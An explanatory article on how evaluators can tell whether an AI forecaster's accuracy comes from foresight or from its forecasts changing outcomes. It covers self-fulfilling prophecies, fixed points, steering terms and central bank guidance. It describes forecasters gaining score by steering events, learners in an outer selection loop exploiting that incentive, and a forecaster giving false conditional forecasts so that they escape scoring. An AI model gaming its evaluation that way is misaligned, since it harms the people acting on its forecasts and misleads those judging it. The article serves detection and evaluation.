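# How to tell whether an AI forecaster anticipates events or shapes them

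## Forecasts that can change what they forecast

An AI forecaster is a computer system that gives probabilities for future events, such as the result of an election or the failure of a company. If people act on those probabilities, the forecast can change the event it is about. Suppose a widely trusted AI forecaster publishes an 80% chance that a bank will fail within the year. Depositors who read this withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the bank fails. Anyone who later checks the forecaster's record will see a confident forecast that came true, but won't be able to tell from the record whether the bank would have failed anyway.

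The puzzle is much older than AI. Economists and sociologists studied it through much of the twentieth century, in bank runs, election polls and business forecasts. Three terms make it easier to discuss. *Influence* is any causal effect of a forecast on the outcome it forecasts, intended or not. A *released forecast* is one that people or systems can see and act on before the outcome is clear. A *sealed forecast* is recorded, but nobody who could act on it sees it until the outcome is clear.

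### What AI forecasters are and how good they have become

Most AI forecasters are ordinary large language models inside a "scaffold", a program that takes the model through a long research process. A worked example comes from Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post of July 2026. Its author asked a system built by the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three helper agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave an answer of 7%, with 212 sources, for $8. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster gave 5–10%. (Nobody can score any of them until 2040.)

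AI forecasters are usually compared with "superforecasters", the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for people whose forecasts are unusually accurate. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute, makes this comparison with some questions from prediction markets and others from databases of things like share prices. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a score of 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the best specialised AI systems scored 68.8 and superforecasters 68.9. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general-purpose models without special tuning scored a little over 61.

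The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) warned in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it last collected superforecasts in 2024. The comparison between AI models and superforecasters therefore rests on a statistical adjustment that accounts for question difficulty but gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment made the same point more angrily in *Not So Fast*. It sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the answer, but its objection is fair.

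The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this weakness by giving people and bots the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, on December 1, that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Only the best bots, as a team, matched the professionals. A team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points, and four of the ten professionals finished above every individual bot. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to everyone.

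People already act on AI forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) quotes a founder of Preseen as saying that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers. Customers of another company, Mantic, use its forecasts in trading decisions. Mantic also supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in the client's sector, and it has worked for the British government. Some forecasts are available to anyone online. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) includes probabilities and reasoning from the Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch systems.

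One Metaculus question from early 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A bot's entry in a forecasting contest probably couldn't move that number much. Forecasts like this are close to sealed even when they are public, so good scores on them are decent evidence of foresight. A probability sold to a hedge fund, or one that a government reads before it decides something, could influence the outcome, and a contest score is little help in judging it.

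### Scoring a forecast

The standard measure of accuracy for probabilities is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the forecaster gives the bank an 80% chance of failing and the bank fails, the score for that question is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If the bank survives, the score is (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model in its sample.

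*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives each of 50 banks an 80% chance of failing and 40 fail, it is well calibrated at 80%. Calibration on its own is a weak test, since a forecaster can pass it by giving every bank the average failure rate. The Brier score also rewards telling the weak banks from the strong ones.

The Brier score is also a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it really believes. If a forecaster believes the bank has a 20% chance of failing and reports 20%, its expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Reporting 10% or 30% instead would worsen the expected score to 0.17. This result holds only if the report does not affect the outcome, a condition that is easy to forget because most ordinary forecasting meets it.

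### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the best-known account of what happens when that condition fails. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, enough depositors believe it and queue to withdraw their savings, and by the end of the next day the bank is insolvent. A self-fulfilling prophecy, in Merton's sense, is an initially false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. Merton contrasts this with astronomy, where predictions about Halley's comet don't change its orbit.

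Merton also saw that self-fulfilling forecasts are hard to evaluate. After the bank collapses, "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right. We can call the prophet wrong only because Merton stipulates that the bank would otherwise have survived for years. Someone evaluating a real forecast isn't told what would have happened without it.

One of Merton's real examples suggests a way to check whether a belief helped cause what it predicted. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that Black workers were strikebreakers. Merton argued that the exclusion came first and left many Black workers with little but strikebreaking jobs. His evidence was that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where unions had let Black workers in. He was comparing industries where unions acted on the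 belief with industries where they had stopped. This was not an experiment, and the industries may have differed in other ways. But the comparison bears on which way the causation ran, which the unionists' own observations did not.

A forecast can also prevent the thing it predicts. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote, though "self-defeating prophecy" is now the more common term. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give an example from traffic in *Performative Prediction*. If a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

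Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself depends largely on how people respond to each other. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, because each wants to get out if the others are getting out. Drivers avoiding a jam are hermits. In the paper's model, if a crowd of trackers fully believes a forecaster, the forecaster can make a correct public forecast even without being able to make a correct private one. A trusted forecaster could therefore be right about bank runs while knowing very little about banks, so evaluators can't infer such knowledge from its accuracy alone.

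### Whether a public forecast can be correct

In 1928, twenty years before Merton, the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible in principle. He wrote that any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome and made the forecast wrong. Correcting for the reaction would not help, because people would react to the corrected forecast too. He illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Professor Moriarty by train. If Holmes plans to ride to the end of the line, Moriarty will wait there, so Holmes should get off early. But Moriarty can work that out and plan to meet him at the earlier stop, in which case Holmes should stay on, and the reasoning never ends.

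Forecasters of the time had the same worry in practice. In *Forecasting the Depression*, Dominquez repeats a story that the economist James Tobin heard from W. L. Crum, a Harvard professor. In the summer of 1929, a statistical assistant at the Harvard Economic Service, whose methods Morgenstern had attacked, noticed that its charts pointed to a sharp downturn. Crum saw no reason for one in current business conditions, and feared that a gloomy forecast from such an influential service could itself do harm. The story is third-hand, but it shows a forecaster considering a forecast's possible effects, months before the crash.

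Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) replied to Morgenstern in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon replied in a paper the same year. Grunberg and Modigliani studied market prices, while Simon studied election polls, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or towards the one behind. Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions, which do not affect events, from public ones, which may. (These are close to sealed and released forecasts.) They then asked whether a public prediction could change events and still come true.

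The bank makes the argument concrete. Write p for the published probability that the bank fails, and R(p) for the actual probability of failure once p is public. R is the *response function*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

R(p) = 0.20 + 0.75p.

If the forecast is not published, the bank has a 20% chance of failing. Publishing that 20% scares some depositors and raises the chance to 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 35%, so the forecast is no longer accurate. Publishing 35% instead raises the chance to about 46%, and publishing 46% raises it to about 55%. This is Morgenstern's endless chase, but the steps get smaller and approach 80%. Publishing 80% leaves the chance at 80%, because 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.80. A forecast that equals the probability of the event after the forecast is published is called a *fixed point*.

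Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a fixed point exists whenever the response function is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, and its values stay within fixed bounds. With a single probability the proof needs only a picture. Draw a square, with the published forecast running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the resulting probability running from 0 to 1 up the side. Then draw the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Every correct public forecast lies on that diagonal, because there the forecast equals the result. Now draw the response function. At the left edge it starts on or above the diagonal, since no probability is below 0. At the right edge it ends on or below the diagonal, since no probability is above 1. A line drawn from one edge to the other without lifting the pencil has to touch the diagonal somewhere, and wherever it does, there is a forecast that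 comes out right after publication. (When there are several quantities to forecast at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem does the same job.)

A correct public forecast may not exist if the probability of the event doesn't change continuously with the forecast. Suppose the government will guarantee all of a bank's deposits if the published chance of failure reaches 50%. The bank has a 10% chance of failing with the guarantee and a 90% chance without it. Every forecast below 50% is then too low and every forecast of 50% or more is too high, so no public forecast can be correct.

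The proof also doesn't show how to find the fixed point. Repeatedly correcting the forecast works for the bank, but not in general. If R(p) = 1 − p, a forecaster that starts at 90% will alternate between 90% and 10% forever, although 50% would be correct. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know the response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) also found that in a more general model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

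To know the response function, a forecaster must know what its own forecast would cause, and it is unclear how well AI forecasters answer such questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions (if A happens, how likely is B?) than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Causal questions are harder still, because A and B may occur together only because they share a cause.

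Morgenstern was wrong about the impossibility, at least where the response is continuous. But the 1954 result makes the evaluator's job harder. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance of failure to each of a hundred banks that had that chance regardless of the forecast. A second forecaster gives the same 80% to each of a hundred banks like the one above, whose chance was 20% until the forecast was published. About eighty banks fail in each group. Both forecasters are well calibrated and have an expected Brier score of 0.16, but the second has caused some sixty failures.

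The fixed point does not even get the best score. If the second forecaster publishes 100% instead of 80%, each bank's chance of failing rises to 95%, and the expected Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.05, even though the forecast is now overconfident and does more damage. The Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* makes the general point in its title. A comment under the post explains that a forecaster can gain points both by being more accurate and by making the outcome more predictable, and that the scoring rule properly handles only the incentive to be accurate. Machine-learning researchers call the study of predictions that change the data used to judge them *performative prediction*, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide success at it into learning and steering.

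Central banks faced this problem long before AI forecasters existed, because they both publish forecasts and act on the economy. When a central bank forecasts weak growth, investors may conclude that its economists know something they don't, or that it is about to cut interest rates, and either conclusion can move bond prices within minutes. Economists call an announcement that only gives a forecast "Delphic" and one that commits the bank to an action "Odyssean". Monetary economists have spent decades trying to separate these effects, usually without a control group, since a central bank has only one economy and cannot keep its forecast from half of it. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note, a machine-learning model typically makes many individual predictions, whereas a central bank makes one about the whole economy. This helps evaluators, because an AI forecaster that covers hundreds of banks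 can publish some of its forecasts and keep others sealed.

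## Define what share of accuracy comes from influence

An evaluator who suspects that a good record is partly due to influence has three questions to answer: whether the forecast changes the outcome, how much of the measured accuracy comes from that change, and whether the forecaster chooses its forecasts for their effects. People often confuse these questions, but a positive answer to one does not imply a positive answer to the others.

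A model's influence on outcomes can make it look either more or less accurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes two kinds of clinical model. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. Staff follow up with the high-risk patients, and when this works, the patient stays at home and the prediction turns out wrong, which makes the model look worse. The other predicts death. Doctors who see a high risk may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies, which makes the model look better. Neither model has to choose its predictions for their effects, since even a fixed formula fitted to old patient records can influence outcomes in these ways.

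An AI system that keeps learning from its scores is a harder case. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out that a system has an incentive to change outcomes whenever doing so would improve its score, but may never learn to act on that incentive. They built a small prediction task in which one wrong answer made a later quantity easier to predict. Learners under ordinary training didn't exploit this, but they often did when the researchers added an outer loop that repeatedly replaced the worst-scoring learners with copies of the best, even though the loss function hadn't changed. So an evaluator can't tell from the scoring rule alone whether a forecaster engages in *selection for effect*, which means choosing one forecast over another because of its effect on the outcome, with or without anything like intent.

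The evaluator can test whether forecasts change outcomes by comparing outcomes when forecasts are released and when they are withheld. Scoring the same forecasts against both sets of outcomes shows how much accuracy this influence adds. Testing whether forecasts are selected for their effect takes a different experiment, in which the evaluator changes what the forecaster could gain from influence and checks whether its forecasts change.

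*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a measure of influence designed for digital platforms. A firm's performative power is the largest average change in people's data that it could cause through any action available to it. An investigator can estimate this without knowing what the firm wants or how its market works, but the measured effect of any one action gives only a lower bound. The same is true for AI forecasters. If the forecasts a system has released so far moved outcomes by two percentage points, other forecasts might have moved them by more.

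### Learning and steering

For the question about accuracy, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner provide a decomposition:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Here θ is the forecaster under evaluation. In machine learning θ stands for a model's parameters, but for an AI forecaster it should also include the scaffold and prompts, since they affect the forecasts too. D(θ) is the distribution of questions and outcomes that arises once people respond to θ. Similarly, φ is whatever forecaster people were responding to before, and D(φ) is its distribution. Risk(θ, D) is θ's average loss on the distribution D, measured here by the Brier score. PR(θ), the *performative risk*, is θ's average loss on D(θ), which its own forecasts have influenced. An ordinary public track record estimates PR(θ).

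The equation holds for any φ because it adds a quantity and then subtracts it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it a tautology. It is useful because it separates two ways of scoring well. Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the loss in a world that doesn't respond to θ, and a forecaster lowers it by *learning*. The part in square brackets is the change in loss when the world does respond, and a forecaster lowers it by *steering*. Steering doesn't have to be intentional, because the bracketed part is only a difference between two averages and would be just as large if the forecaster had changed the outcomes by accident.

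How the total divides depends on the choice of φ. A platform replacing one model with another will naturally use the old model as φ, but this would be a bad choice for an evaluator. Suppose a forecaster published an 80% chance of failure for the bank last year and publishes 80% again this year. If φ is last year's forecast, the steering part is zero because both forecasts frighten depositors equally, even though publishing the forecast raises the chance of failure from 20% to 80%.

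The better baseline is a world in which the forecaster releases nothing. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar baseline, an initial distribution on which the first model trains before any model is deployed. If φ stands for releasing nothing, Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the Brier score of the forecasts when they are sealed, and PR(θ) is their Brier score when they are released. The *steering term* is the released score minus the sealed score. Since lower Brier scores are better, a negative steering term means the forecasts gained accuracy through influence.

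One weakness of this baseline is that it removes one forecaster and leaves its rivals in place. In a model by Hardt and colleagues, competition between just two firms with interchangeable services can leave neither with any performative power. Something similar could happen if five AI forecasters all published about 80% for the same bank. Withholding any one forecast would change little, so each forecaster would have a steering term near zero, even though the five together might start a run. To measure their joint effect, an evaluator has to withhold all five forecasts.

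The decomposition also assumes that earlier forecasts have no lasting effect. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the basic theory treats each model as if it were the first ever deployed. If depositors are still nervous from last month's warning, a forecast sealed this month is scored in a world that earlier releases have already changed, and the steering term will look smaller than it is.

### A worked example

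Suppose that a start-up is trying to close a funding round, and that investors are readier to join a round they expect to succeed. If nobody releases a forecast, rounds like this one close 60% of the time. If a forecaster releases the probability p, the round closes with probability

0.36 + 0.4p.

Each extra ten points in the forecast therefore adds four points to the chance of success. The numbers are invented.

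Forecaster A forecasts an 80% chance of success. If that forecast is released, the chance becomes 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 68%, and A's expected Brier score is 0.68 × 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.64 = 0.232. If it stays sealed, the chance is 60% and A's expected score is 0.60 × 0.04 + 0.40 × 0.64 = 0.280. Forecaster B forecasts 60%. Releasing that forecast leaves the chance at 60%, so B's expected score is 0.240 whether or not the forecast is released.

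| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 80% | 60% |
| Chance of success, forecast sealed | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of success, forecast released | 68% | 60% |
| Brier score, sealed | 0.280 | 0.240 |
| Brier score, released | 0.232 | 0.240 |
| Steering term | −0.048 | 0 |

A ranks first on the public record, but B ranks first on the sealed record. B's forecast matches the chance of success exactly. A's forecast of 80% is 20 points off, but its influence offsets that error and gives it the best possible score when released. A customer choosing from a public leaderboard would therefore pick A, even though B estimates the chance of success more accurately.

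A percentage is a poor way to express how much of A's accuracy comes from influence, because it can exceed 100%. A forecaster that always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.250 whatever happens, so it is a convenient baseline. A beats this baseline by 0.018 when its forecasts are released and loses to it by 0.030 when they are sealed. Influence therefore improved A's score by 0.048, which is about 270% of its 0.018 advantage over the baseline. Evaluators would do better to report the sealed score, the released score and the difference.

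With the Brier score there is a simple link between the steering term and the size of the influence. If the forecast is p and the event has probability q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to p² + q(1 − 2p). Release changes q and leaves p alone. So for a single forecast,

steering term = (change in the event's probability) × (1 − 2p).

For A this gives 0.08 × (−0.6) = −0.048, as before. Since 1 − 2p lies between −1 and 1, the steering term can't be larger than the influence that produced it. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that a firm's performative power limits what it can gain by steering.

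A small steering term is also poor evidence of small influence. The formula gives a released forecast of 50% a steering term of zero, even if it moved the event's probability by 30 points. Across many questions, gains and losses can cancel, as they might for a hospital that averaged the scores of its readmission and mortality models. And a forecast above 50% scores better whenever its release raises the event's probability, even past the forecast itself. If releasing a 60% forecast raised the probability from 60% to 90%, the score would improve by 0.06, although the forecast would then be 30 points too low.

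*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) splits the Brier score another way, which explains that odd result. The expected score is (q − p)² + q(1 − q), where the first term is the squared gap between the forecast p and the true probability q, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is and peaks at q = 50%. For A, release narrows the gap from 20 points to 12, which improves the score by 0.0256. It also moves the true probability further from 50%, which improves the score by another 0.0224, so nearly half of A's gain comes from making the event easier to predict.

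### Why calibration cannot settle the matter

A calibration check on public forecasts would show that A is overconfident, because A forecasts 80% and the rounds close 68% of the time. It would not reveal A's influence, because a forecaster with no influence that gave 80% to events with a 68% chance would have the same calibration record.

A forecast at a fixed point, like the 80% for the bank, passes the check no matter how strongly it influences the outcome. When sealed, that forecast has an expected score of 0.52, more than twice as bad as always forecasting 50%. When released, it scores 0.16, so its steering term is −0.36. If an event's probability became whatever the forecaster published, every forecast would be perfectly calibrated, even if the forecaster knew nothing.

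Finer checks on the public record don't show how much of a forecaster's accuracy comes from influence. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) considers multicalibration, which requires forecasts to match frequencies within many subgroups as well as overall. Forecasts about banks, for example, would have to match frequencies among small banks, foreign banks and so on. This is equivalent to passing a set of statistical tests that try to tell real outcomes from outcomes simulated using the forecasts. Perdomo proves that standard learning algorithms can find such a forecaster efficiently, however its forecasts affect the outcomes, as long as the outcomes stay within fixed bounds. The algorithm only has to keep learning from what happens after its own forecasts, without modeling its influence. Perdomo writes that someone who sees the resulting data "might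 seemingly believe that f is not influencing the data at all", where f is the forecaster.

Perdomo gives an example in which an event's probability is always one point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher forecasts. No single forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster that switches at random between 50% and a very slightly higher number is almost perfectly calibrated, because its errors cancel. Its expected Brier score is 0.25, about the worst possible here. If it forecast 0% instead, the event would have a 1% chance and the expected score would be 0.01. A forecast of 100% would score the same. An evaluator who saw only the forecasts near 50% would conclude that the event was as random as a coin toss, even though the forecaster could have made it nearly certain or nearly impossible.

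Calibration can help detect influence if the evaluator checks it both with and without the forecast's release. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) studies models that doctors use to decide whom to treat. It proves that if a model is calibrated on historical patients and stays calibrated once doctors use it, then using it made no difference to outcomes. Either the doctors treated everyone as before, or the treatments they changed had no effect. One number can't equal two different probabilities, so if releasing a forecast changes an event's probability, the forecast must be miscalibrated with release, without it, or both.

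The proof assumes two groups of patients, and averages can hide influence when there are more. For example, a forecaster might give 60% to each of a hundred start-ups that would have had a 60% chance anyway. Releasing the forecasts raises the chance to 70% for half of them and lowers it to 50% for the other half. The forecaster is calibrated whether or not its forecasts are released, but releasing them changes every start-up's prospects. Evaluators should look for effects within groups that might respond differently.

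A forecaster's ability to rank cases is no safer a guide. van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and gives the treatment only to patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the best outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who would have benefited lose the treatment and die sooner, so the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better. In other settings, a model's ranking gets worse because it helps the patients it flagged, and a hospital that monitors only accuracy might withdraw it.

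### Asking for two forecasts

Relying on sealed scores alone leads to the opposite mistake. Suppose rounds in the funding example close only 50% of the time if nobody releases a forecast, perhaps because investors overlook the company until someone publishes one. Released forecasts work as before, so a released forecast of 60% still leads to a 60% chance that the round closes.

An honest forecaster that knows its forecast will be public should say 60%. That forecast will be exactly right, with an expected Brier score of 0.240. If the evaluator seals the same forecast, its expected score is 0.260, and a rival that said 50% would get 0.250. The honest forecaster loses on the sealed record because its forecast assumed that people would see it. Its steering term is −0.020, negative like A's, even though it chose 60% because 60% was true. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum named both kinds of mistake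 in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* (1963): self-fulfilling predictions create "spurious confirmation" and self-frustrating ones create "spurious disconfirmation".

The remedy is to ask for two forecasts on every question, one assuming the forecaster releases nothing and one assuming it releases its forecast. The evaluator then scores each forecast in its own condition. The honest forecaster says 50% and 60%, and is right both times. Its scores are 0.250 and 0.240. The second is better only because a 60% event is slightly easier to predict than a 50% one, not because the forecaster knows more about the second case. Comparisons of foresight between forecasters should use the sealed forecasts. The steering term still comes from scoring the released forecast in both conditions.

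Asking for both numbers also lets the evaluator check the forecaster's own estimate of its influence, which is the gap between them. The honest forecaster correctly expects release to add ten points. If A in the original example gave 60% for the sealed case and 80% for the released one, it would be implying that releasing its forecast adds 20 points to the chance of success, when it actually adds eight.

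Boeken and colleagues supply the theory behind this in their work on conditional forecasts. They show that a forecasting problem with no correct answer can gain one if the forecaster conditions on whatever carries the forecast's effect. In their example, officials impose social distancing when a forecaster predicts many Covid-19 cases, which prevents those cases. If the forecaster predicts few cases, the officials do nothing and cases rise. Neither forecast comes true, but a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the officials decide.

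A sealed forecast has the same advantage, because nobody sees the number and it can't change the outcome. Once a forecast is released, the outcome depends on which number the forecaster chose. To remove that dependence, the forecaster would have to condition on people's reactions, for instance by estimating how likely the bank is to fail if depositors withdraw a tenth of its deposits this week and how likely if they don't. This works only if the forecast affects the bank's chance of failure solely through withdrawals, and nothing else causes both the withdrawals and the failure. Real bank runs seldom meet the second condition, because the bad news that alarms depositors often hurts the bank in other ways.

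Even with two forecasts, the Brier score still rewards influence in the released condition, where A's 80% beats B's 60%. Boeken and colleagues propose subtracting an estimate of the event's unpredictability from the score, so that only the gap between forecast and frequency counts. The evaluator can estimate that unpredictability from repeated outcomes of the same kind. With this change, B's 60% beats A's 80% even on released forecasts. But the 80% forecast for the bank would get a perfect score, because the corrected score measures only calibration and so can't detect influence.

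If conditional forecasts determine which condition comes about, they also give a forecaster a new way to cheat. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which a decision-maker takes whichever of two options has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports them honestly, the decision-maker takes the 50% option and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If the forecaster instead gives 20% for the better option and 25% for the worse, the decision-maker takes the worse option and the expected score improves to about 0.19. The false forecast isn't scored, because the decision-maker never tries the better option. Releasing only the most alarming forecasts would create the same problem, because a forecaster could then influence which questions counted towards its sealed score. Evaluators should therefore choose which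 forecasts to release without looking at them, for example by lot.

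## List the ways a forecast can affect its outcome

The steering term measures how much accuracy a forecaster gains through influence, but not how that influence works. An evaluator also needs to know the mechanism, because it determines who or what must not see a sealed forecast. If a bank fails because depositors read a forecast and panic, keeping the forecast out of the news is enough. If other banks' computers cut off the bank's credit whenever the forecast passes 50%, the evaluator also has to keep the number from those computers.

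### A forecast or a promise

Central bank announcements are the best-studied case of statements that could affect the economy in more than one way. In January 2012 the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates in the United States, said it expected economic conditions to justify exceptionally low rates until at least "late 2014". Its main rate was already close to zero, so it had little room to stimulate the economy by cutting further. In *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012) pointed out that the public could take this as a forecast that the economy would stay weak for almost three years, with the committee responding as it usually would, or as a promise to keep rates low even after the economy had recovered.

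The statement is Delphic if read as a forecast and Odyssean if read as a promise. Campbell and colleagues took these names from the oracle at Delphi and from Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song.

The two readings have opposite effects on the economy. A company that expects three weak years has a reason to put off investment, while one that expects low rates to last into a recovery has a reason to invest now. But the promise is hard to believe, because when the recovery comes, the committee will want to raise rates and will already have had the benefit of promising not to.

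Experts disagreed about which kind of announcement "late 2014" was. When Campbell and colleagues presented their paper, the economist David Romer objected that the committee had explicitly justified low rates by its forecast of economic conditions, so the plain wording was Delphic. Laurence Meyer had surveyed 100 market participants, and 98 of them understood it as a forecast. Eric Swanson replied that it was partly a commitment anyway, since the Federal Reserve (the Fed) would now find it harder to raise rates than if it had said nothing. (One of the paper's authors, Charles Evans, regularly attended the committee's meetings, but the paper uses only public information.)

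Professional forecasters didn't all interpret the Fed's guidance the same way either. In *Forward Guidance and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (2018), Andrade, Gaballo and colleagues studied a survey of them from August 2011 to late 2012, when the Fed was naming dates until which it expected to keep rates low. Their disagreement about short-term interest rates one and two years ahead fell to a record low, yet some raised their forecasts of inflation and consumption growth while others cut theirs. The optimists expected lower rates than the Fed's past behaviour would imply for the economy they forecast, which fits reading the guidance as a promise, but the pessimists didn't. An evaluator who asked only whether people believed the interest-rate forecast would have missed this split, because nearly all of them did.

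Some of the confusion comes from mixing up what a speaker intends with what listeners perceive. Sutherland, in *Forward Guidance and Expectation Formation*, classified announcements by their wording and found that over 30 years only four of eight central banks had made a real commitment about future rates. The four did not include the Fed, but they did include the Bank of Canada, which used the word "commits" in April 2009 when it said it would hold its rate until mid-2010 if the inflation outlook allowed it.

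### When a promise adds nothing

In *Forward Guidance*, Bassetto (2019) asks whether an explicit promise achieves anything beyond what the speaker's actions would achieve alone. The paper models a central bank and the public as players in a repeated game. The bank's announcements are "cheap talk", meaning that they don't limit what it can do later. This fairly describes the FOMC, which met eight times a year and could have voted to raise rates at any meeting, whatever it had said before.

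In Bassetto's example, the bank wants 2% inflation but is always tempted to push output 1% above its normal level, which it can do temporarily by creating more inflation than households expect. In one equilibrium, the bank announces 2%, households believe it, and the bank delivers, because a single broken promise would lead households to expect inflation above 40% from then on. In another, the bank announces nothing. Households expect 2% as long as the bank has always delivered it, and they respond to a lapse in the same way. Inflation and output are identical in both equilibria. Bassetto proves that in this model, if the bank knows nothing that the public doesn't, letting it make announcements does not change the set of payoffs it could end up with.

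Announcements become useful when the bank has private information. If it knows more than the public about the economy, it should usually publish that knowledge directly, because its planned interest rate only roughly indicates what it knows. If it knows more about its own aims or beliefs, announcing its plans is the natural way to share them. Duarte (2019), in *Comment on "Forward guidance"*, reports that these conclusions hold when interest rates have a lower limit, as they did in 2012.

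The theorem only covers which outcomes are possible, though. The game has many equilibria, and Bassetto's model doesn't explain how people arrive at one of them. The proof replaces the bank's announcements with random signals that everyone can see, since any such signal can coordinate people. In practice, the announcement may be the only signal that everyone is watching. A bank that could either survive or suffer a run might therefore fail because of a forecast that contained no information.

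### What carries over to AI forecasters

A central bank sets the interest rate it forecasts, but an AI forecaster usually controls nothing. Its forecasts can act as commitments only if its owner or users have tied an action to them, or if the AI can itself act. A trading program might buy whenever the forecast passes 75%, a lender might refuse any applicant with a forecast default risk above 10%, and a hospital might use a threshold to decide which patients to treat first.

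For these cases, Bassetto's argument suggests asking what people didn't know before the forecast came out. Suppose an investment fund automatically joins any funding round with a forecast of at least 75%. If other investors know this rule and can work out the forecast themselves, publishing it won't change what they expect, because the fund already has the forecast and will follow its rule either way. If they know the rule but can't work out the forecast, publishing it tells them whether the fund will join.

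An AI forecaster can have private information in this sense even if it reads only public web pages. Campbell and colleagues note that the Fed's advantage over the public might come from processing data better, without access to secret data. The same could be true of a system that reads 200 sources in five minutes.

Even a purely Delphic forecast can influence its outcome, because true information often changes what happens. Suppose a forecaster notices that a start-up has signed a large customer and mentions this in its reasoning. Investors who had missed the news join the funding round, and the round succeeds. The forecaster told the truth and the investors acted sensibly, but the round would have failed without the forecast.

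### Five routes to an outcome

In the funding example, releasing forecaster A's 80% forecast raised the chance of success from 60% to 68%. The table lists five ways a forecast could have this effect, and several may operate at once.

| Route | How the forecast helps the round close | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| People learn something and respond | Investors take the 80% as evidence that the company is good | Opinions of the company change, mostly among people who knew little about it |
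| People follow the forecast because others will | Investors expect the 80% to attract other investors | The same forecast has more effect on people who know that others have seen it |
| A rule triggers an action | A fund's program joins every round with a forecast of at least 75% | Success rates jump at the threshold |
| The forecaster or its owner acts | The owner invests in the company | Trades, payments or messages come from the forecaster or its owner, even when nobody else has seen the forecast |
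| Someone influences how the question is resolved | The company announces that the round has closed before the money arrives | The recorded outcome conflicts with independent evidence |

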